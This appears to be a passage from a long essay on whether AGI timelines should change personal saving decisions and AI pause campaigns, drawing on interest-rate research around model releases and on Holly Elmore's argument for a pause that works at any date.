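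People who discuss their finances online often leave out that an extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who already has more. In one exchange, a writer advised people in their thirties or younger to spend most dollars today rather than after 2050. A reader replied that he would rather save $1,000 if it could become $1 million by 2040. That makes sense for someone who could use the millionth dollar almost as well as the first, perhaps because he plans to give it away. The argument is weaker for someone saving to live comfortably, and neither saver knows whether governments would let investors keep such gains.

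### Impatience, growth and the interest rate

Economists usually describe the choice between spending now and later with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of spending. Impatience, ρ, is how much less a person values the same satisfaction a year later. The parameter γ measures how much they dislike having plenty in one year and little in another.

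The rule comes from comparing one unit spent this year with the same unit saved. Saving it gives 1 + r units next year, whose value the person divides by 1 + ρ for impatience. If spending grows by g, each extra unit next year is also worth less by a factor of (1 + g)^γ. The person has no reason to save more or less when (1 + r) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ, which is roughly the rule above when the rates are small. The researcher's utility function, ln c, is the case where γ is 1.

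A household can't set the interest rate, so it uses the rule to choose how fast its spending should grow, g = (r − ρ)/γ. With an interest rate of 3 per cent, impatience of 1 per cent and a γ of 1, spending should grow by 2 per cent a year. Adding a 2 per cent risk of death each year, or 18 per cent over ten years, has almost the same effect as raising impatience from 1 to 3 per cent, because the saver may not be alive to enjoy later spending. Spending should then stay flat, which means spending more now and saving less.

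A chance of losing her wages is a reason to save more. If the loss would halve her spending, each unit she spends would then be worth twice as much to her. If q is the chance of losing her wages next year, her old plan remains best when 0.98 × (1 + q) = 1, so q is also about 2 per cent. If γ is 2, each unit is worth four times as much after the loss, and a 0.7 per cent chance of it is enough to offset the 2 per cent risk of death.

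### What people do when they expect shorter lives

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews some evidence that people respond to the risk of death as the rule predicts. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and lengthened lives, people there saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment in the same country, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they could expect to live longer. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learn later.

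Evidence about how dangers to everyone affect saving is thinner. A comparison of 19 developed countries in the 1980s suggested that people saved less where they were more worried about nuclear war, but countries differ in many other ways that affect saving.

The Malawi experiment is the most informative of these, because the researchers changed people's beliefs and then observed what they did. Researchers could run a similar experiment with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but they would also have to record what participants expected AGI to do. Two people who both came to expect it sooner might change their saving in opposite directions, and the average would then show no effect. Participants would also have to believe the forecast, and it is harder to convince people of a forecast than of a blood test result.

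### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

If most people expected to be much richer or dead in twenty years, they would try to save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. Chow and colleagues therefore propose using long-term real interest rates to forecast AI. With a γ of 1, impatience of 1 per cent and ordinary growth of 1 per cent a year, the real rate should be 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the real rate should be 31 per cent.

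Real rates were far below that. In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that 30- to 50-year rates were low, so either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They prefer interest rates to share prices as evidence because share prices are ambiguous. AI may raise profits, but faster growth also makes investors value distant profits less, the winning company may not be publicly listed, and shares are worthless if AI kills everyone.

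Low rates rule out less than they may seem to. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that causes growth above 30 per cent a year or human extinction. A machine could meet most definitions of AGI without doing either. Investors may also think such AI is possible but unlikely. If they saw a 10 per cent chance of 30 per cent annual growth over the next decade, and otherwise expected 1 per cent, the ten-year real rate should be only about one percentage point higher than if they ruled out the boom. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade also adds about one point, because a payment is worth almost as little to someone who has become fourteen times richer as to someone who has died.

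Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth in dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rates, so the effect of a one-point change is easy to miss among everything else that moves them. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not nearly certain of explosive growth or extinction within a few decades, but they don't show whether a household's own credence should be 5 or 15 per cent.

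### Bond yields when new models come out

A finer test is how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined yields on US government bonds, the returns buyers earn by holding them, around major AI model releases. The first version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025.

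Bond yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The decline tended to begin two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found changes as extreme as the real ones about 4 per cent of the time when they measured from 15 trading days before each date to 15 after it. With 30 days on each side, they found them 13 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

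They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around that time. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but not around the 13 where it moved later. The result had the same direction whichever one, two or three releases they left out, but leaving out some pairs and trios made it statistically insignificant.

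The simple rule predicts the opposite, since news that AI is closer should raise yields. If γ is 2 and the rule is right, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress convinced investors that growth would nearly stop. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

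Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, confirmed the direction using four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. In the three-day windows around 26 model releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. These falls count against reading the rise of about one point in all four estimates since 2020 or 2021 as a sign that investors had started to expect transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi had used most of the same releases, so this is more a check on their method than a second sample. The falls also averaged only about a hundredth of a point per release, far less than the falls over several weeks.

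The kind of model released also seems to matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell around releases of closed ones. If investors cared only about how close AGI was, the two kinds of release would be unlikely to have opposite effects.

### Why yields might fall on good news

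Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite from the same pattern. They argue that investors take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise news about it would not move government bond prices. Both readings need an assumption about how beliefs affect prices, and economists have proposed several.

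Uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. A fuller version of the rule subtracts a term for it:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var(g)

With a γ of 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. But if investors also became less certain about growth, with its standard deviation rising from 2 points to about 10, the rate would fall back to where it started. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of such a rise in uncertainty in their data, at least under the simplified model they use.

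The researcher's fear of losing her wages may explain more. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI does most human work and the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares. Everyone else has reason to want safe savings, which keeps interest rates low. In the version described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, because those with more capital will benefit at the expense of the rest. They save more, yet interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. Someone who sees rates move can't tell from the direction alone which model applies.

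Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because investors expect more growth, not less. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make U.S. government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it. If so, the cost of insuring against a U.S. default should also fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it around the releases.

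Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI mainly gave people more of what they already have, they would soon want little more of it, but if it kept inventing things they badly wanted, such as treatments for ageing, money would stay valuable however rich they became, and they would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but note that it does not weaken their argument about extinction.

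One critic attacks that part too, arguing that people should plan for the futures in which they survive. The critic compares them to a losing card player, who should assume that the cards needed to win are still to come because nothing else can help. But a card player gets nothing until the end of the game, while a household can enjoy its money along the way. If the researcher gives up a holiday to save, she loses the holiday for certain, and she has only an 80 per cent chance of seeing the future she saved for.

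### When lost wages outweigh the risk of death

Bond prices therefore do little to change the researcher's own decision. She still has to judge what AGI would do to her, and the answer depends heavily on what she would live on if her earnings stopped.

In the two-period example, the effects of the two risks on her saving cancelled out when death was three times as likely as lost earnings. If she is more averse to hardship, with γ equal to 2, an extra unit is worth sixteen times as much to her when she lives on 20 as when she lives on 80. Death would then have to be more than fifteen times as likely as lost earnings before she should save less than 20. A household with nothing but its savings to fall back on should therefore usually respond to the threat of AGI by saving more, even if it thinks extinction is quite likely.

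But suppose the government would pay her 40 in the later period if AI took her job. With her savings of 20, she could then spend 60, and an extra unit of spending would be worth only 1.8 times as much to her as it would if she were spending 80. For her to keep saving 20, losing her earnings would have to be about 1.3 times as likely as dying. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should save a little less than she does now, whereas without the payment she should save more.

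The loss from leaving her plan unchanged varies just as widely. In the original case, where γ is 1 and there is no government payment, she should save 25 if there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI that is equally likely to kill her or end her earnings. Saving 20 instead leaves her worse off by about as much as losing half a unit of spending today, a negligible loss. If AGI would certainly end her earnings and leave her alive, she should save 32, and saving 20 is equivalent to losing 3.5 units, or more than 4 per cent of her current spending.

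## A campaign for a pause that is meant to fit every date

A household can ignore the date of AGI when it plans its savings only if the dangers it faces happen to cancel out. Some campaigners say their plan doesn't depend on such a coincidence. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) writes that people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "too high and too close", and that they should now work on solutions instead of discussing dates. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, proposes an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models, until it is safe to continue.

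PauseAI (2024) proposes that nobody train a system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants individual countries to start at once, but it doesn't expect them to hold back for long unless their rivals do too, so it asks for a global treaty. The ban would cover only the largest general models, according to PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*.

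Elmore accepts that a good forecast can help people plan their own work and can persuade outsiders, but she criticizes people who change course with every new forecast. She thinks a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if small changes in timelines would upset it. She says the demand for a pause works in many scenarios because it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4.

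### Best at every date, or merely acceptable

Elmore has seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. A made-up example shows how this can be a mistake. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 5 in its fifth. Its founder could instead spend six months finding a faster project that does 2 units a year. If AGI makes both projects useless after one or two years, they will have done equal good. After three years, the slow one will have done 6 units and the fast one 5, and after five years the totals will be 15 and 9. The slow project never does less good, so the founder should keep it whatever she believes about timelines.

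Like mending the leaking roof, the campaign is at least as good as the alternative whenever AGI arrives, so learning the date would not improve the decision. Few slow projects meet this condition. A book, for instance, does no good if AGI arrives before people can read it.

A plan can also be acceptable for every date without being the best for any of them, like the housing researcher's hedge. Someone with such a plan still has a reason to care about timelines, because better information about them could lead her to a better plan.

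One reader of Elmore's post granted that slowing AI down has downsides but defended it as the plan that works in the largest number of future scenarios. Even if it does, another plan might be better in the most likely scenarios.

Much of what Elmore says supports only the weaker claim that small changes in a forecast shouldn't change a plan. If someone spreads her credence evenly over fifty years and then moves the whole range by two years, her credence that AGI will arrive by any given date changes by at most four percentage points. The researcher's hedge is her best option at any credence from 20 to 75 per cent, so a change that small will rarely affect her decision.

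Most people who replied to Elmore accepted this much. Benjamin Todd agreed that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month, but thought forecasts had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans. Another reader thought the differences between 2, 5 and 20 years matter to decisions but finer distinctions often don't. A third objected that the argument works only for small disagreements, and cited Ege Erdil, who expected sustained economic growth above 5 per cent a year to be about 35 years away.

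### Does a pause meet the condition?

A pause is meant to change when AGI arrives, so the test has to use the dates on which AGI would have arrived without a pause. The pause also has to be better than every alternative, including a treaty that takes effect only when a danger appears. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes such a treaty, under which countries would pause AI once their AI safety institutes judged its risks, including loss of control, unacceptable.

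Suppose that "soon" means within three years, and that the three policies have these values for society:

| Policy | AGI would otherwise come soon | AGI would otherwise be decades away |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 10 |
| Pause now | 10 | 6 |
| Treaty with a trigger | 7 | 9 |

The early pause loses 4 points if AGI is far off, because it delays benefits and harms later campaigns. The treaty loses a little in each case, because the institutes might notice the danger too late and because inspections cost money. On these figures, not pausing is best if the chance of AGI coming soon is below 12.5 per cent, pausing now is best if it is above 50 per cent, and the treaty is best in between. A pause therefore fails the test, because the best policy depends on the date.

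Elmore could fairly object that these figures understate the stakes, since a pause might prevent human extinction. Suppose that, if AGI would otherwise come soon, pausing now is worth 100 and the treaty 70. Pausing now is then the best policy if the chance of AGI coming soon is above 9 per cent. Even Toby Ord, who gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within three years, is just above that threshold. Someone who relied on Laplace's rule and got 4 per cent would still prefer the treaty. With stakes this high, a pause suits most people in the debate because their credences are above a low threshold, but it still isn't the best policy at every date.

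In a reply under her post, Elmore seems to rely on a threshold herself. She doubts that the exact level of risk or urgency matters much once the chance of doom is above about 5 per cent. Under the threshold formula, that figure implies that the gain from a pause that was needed would be 19 times the loss from one that wasn't. But the total chance of catastrophe doesn't settle when to pause, because someone could put it at 10 per cent and expect nearly all of that risk to fall after 2050.

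Elmore's claim that the risk is "too close" is also a loose belief about dates. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, she argued for a pause without mentioning dates, saying that people don't know what they are doing and need time to work out how to control AI. That argument is more convincing if the next models could escape control than if such models are decades away. Other supporters of a pause rely openly on early dates. *Is pausing AI possible?* argues that there may be too little time to solve alignment, because AGI could be less than five years away.

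### What a pause would cost if AGI is far off

According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, many people find a global pause politically unpalatable because the missing pieces of AGI may take a long time to find. If the search is long, the pause would hold back useful models that posed little danger. PauseAI's limits on the ban reduce this problem. Specialised tools would be exempt, and since the ban applies to training, people could presumably keep using the models they already have.

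The harm from a pause also depends on how long it lasts. If AGI is far off and engineers can soon show that the next models are safe, the pause might end quickly and do little harm. But if regulators demand a proof of safety that nobody can supply, they might block harmless models for decades. A reader of *AI pause*, a 2026 post in favour of pausing as soon as possible, doubted that governments would agree to a pause without a framework for ending it.

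Campaigners could also lose credibility. Another reader of Elmore's post asked whether people would stop listening to those who had boldly and wrongly predicted early AGI. Elmore agreed that campaigners should try to convince people that AI is dangerous, not that superintelligence is imminent. A campaign that gives no date can't get the date wrong, but people may still lose interest if it calls the danger "too close" for twenty years.

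### Does an early pause make a later one harder?

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that a pause would do far more good once AI can automate its own improvement. He said that having two years instead of two months to make such a system safe could matter enormously, and that politicians would be more willing to act once the evidence was clear. He feared that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the opportunity for a later one. He saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the point when AI can improve itself. According to Elmore, he later told her that he had meant pauses by one side alone.

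When a reader raised Shulman's argument, Elmore replied that trying to time a pause is too clever. She thinks people need time to get used to the idea, and that an accident will help the cause only if they have already heard that a pause could prevent one. Another reader added that influence tends to grow with success, as when American presidents who get their bills through Congress find it easier to pass more. *AI pause* also argues that governments can't stop AI at a precise moment, and that the first attempt at a pause shouldn't come when it matters most.

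Covid may be a counterexample. One commenter on *AI pause* thinks that people judged the restrictions more harshly afterwards and that opponents have had years to organise, so the public may be less willing to accept them next time. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. OpenAI's second pause in training in 2026 came soon after its first, but one company stopping its own work after an incident is weak evidence about what voters and governments would do.

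Suppose that a pause at the critical time would be worth 10, a pause now is worth 1, and the chance of getting the later pause is 30 per cent if nobody pauses now. If an early pause changes that chance to q, it is worthwhile when

1 + 10q > 10 × 0.3

or when q is above 20 per cent. An early pause can therefore make a later one somewhat less likely and still be worth having. One commenter on *AI pause* thought it about equally likely that pausing early would raise or lower the chance of a later pause. If the possible rise and fall are the same size, they cancel out on average, and the early pause is worth having for its own sake.

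But if AGI is decades away, a pause now might itself do more harm than good. If its own value is −1, it has to raise the chance of the later pause above 40 per cent. Campaigners and their critics therefore disagree about both politics and how soon the critical time will come.

### Campaign choices that depend on the date

The best way to pursue a pause could depend on the date even if the demand itself did not. Trevor Levin made this point in reply to Elmore. He agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but disagreed that they already know what they need to know. He argued that PauseAI's own political strategy should depend on whether the present US administration will make the main decisions about AI. If those decisions are far off, the people making them may not remember what anyone said in 2025, so public campaigning would be worth less relative to research or training.

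Oscar Delaney added that someone who thinks transformative AI is very likely to arrive by January 2029 should specialise in persuading Republicans, whereas on longer timelines Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency. The best form of pause also depends on timelines. *We're Not Ready* tentatively judges that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power was likely to overturn, was patchily enforced, and did not slow progress in chips and algorithms. Such an order might be the only measure quick enough if AGI arrives in 2027, but it would be almost useless if AGI arrives in 2045.

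A global treaty has the opposite problem, because it could come too late. One commenter on *AI pause* expects campaigners to need time to build support and write detailed proposals, and then expects a first round of negotiations to fail before countries try again. If they do agree, the pause will probably begin two years later. If all this takes five years and AGI would have come in one, the treaty is useless. A treaty campaign may therefore work best if AGI would arrive at an intermediate date, with enough time to negotiate but not enough to make AI safe without a pause. Another commenter thinks the US government could stop the largest American companies quickly if it wanted to, and settle the details later.

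Campaigners can also pressure the companies directly. The organisers of a July 2026 march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to ask the companies' leaders to commit to pausing if the others did. After an earlier protest, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, and OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination, including slower development, to become more important. One supporter believes the protest was instrumental in OpenAI's statement, but says the reasons have to stay private for now, so outsiders can't check the claim.

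A post on AI governance written soon after ChatGPT appeared makes its advice depend much more on dates. It contrasts AGI arriving before 2030, in about 5 to 10 years, with AGI arriving in 15 to 20 years or more. If AGI comes early, one of fewer than 15 existing companies will probably build it, and national governments will be too slow to help much, so the post recommends persuading the companies to take safety seriously, recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people, and accepting riskier projects. If AGI comes later, it recommends building a broader community, forming ties with AI researchers in China and working with national governments.

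For early arrival, the post also advises against publicising AGI's risks to the general public and warns against relying on agreements among many parties. This is close to the opposite of Elmore's campaign, which seeks public support for an international treaty. However, the post assigns only 60 per cent confidence to the claim that avoiding publicity makes more sense on early timelines than on late ones.

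That advice is now mostly out of date. It was meant to avoid alerting governments to the power of AGI, and the post says it applies only while they know little about the subject. The United States and China now discuss advanced AI at the highest level, so a campaigner would tell them little they don't already know. The warning about agreements among many parties still applies, because negotiations are slow whether or not governments are interested.

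### When sceptics and believers wanted the same thing

Believers in early AGI and sceptics once recommended almost identical precautions. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander observed that both groups wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work on AI risk, without panicking or banning AI research. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that even a small chance of some of the feared scenarios justified time and effort.

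Forecasts didn't clearly divide the two camps either. In a survey from that period, AI researchers on average gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who led organisations worried about AI, expected it significantly later. Alexander thought the serious disagreement was about how soon to start preparing, and whether AI might advance too quickly for people to deal with the danger when it came.

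People with different credences could agree in 2015 because the proposals would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. Suppose a small research programme loses 1 unit of value if nobody needs it and gains 99 if somebody does. It is worth funding if the chance that it will be needed is above 1 per cent, so people who put that chance at 5 and 50 per cent should both support it. If a pause would lose 300 units when it wasn't needed and gain 700 when it was, the threshold would be 30 per cent, and the same two people should disagree. Alexander agreed wholeheartedly with the sceptics that demanding bans on AI research was foolish, so the consensus of 2015 excluded the measure that PauseAI now wants.

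Agreement on less drastic measures has lasted. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague joined the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in listing policies that make sense on any timeline. At the time, the three forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were between 2030 and 2035, while the sceptics expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

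They agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that governments should build up their own expertise and watch for rapid progress that isn't public. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons or make government decisions. This list is far more demanding than the one from 2015, but it doesn't include a pause, and it describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good.

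The agreement does not extend to larger proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) proposes a global treaty with an international body to monitor AI, a ban on large training runs and restrictions on research. A person could support both outside audits and this treaty, but would need a much higher credence in dangerous AI to justify the treaty.

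In 2025 both sides also shared a forecast that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the much earlier dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in November 2026. They can still support audits and disclosure for the same reasons as before, since those policies never depended on a late date. But the earlier they expect dangerous AI, the less likely they are to think these policies are enough.

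### A stable plan may be a new one

Suppose that Elmore is right and that campaigning for a pause is the best thing the housing researcher could do, whether AGI comes in two years or forty. She can then stop following the forecasts, but not knowing when AGI will come doesn't justify going on with her book, because campaigning would be better at every date.

The researcher may have less to give up than this suggests. Elmore ends her post by asking readers to talk less about timelines and more about calling their representatives. A call takes a few minutes, so if the researcher thinks a pause would do more good than harm, she can make the call and still write the book. Working full-time for the campaign would mean giving up a valuable book, and if AGI is decades away, the campaign could have started later. For that decision, she still has to consider how likely AGI is to arrive early.
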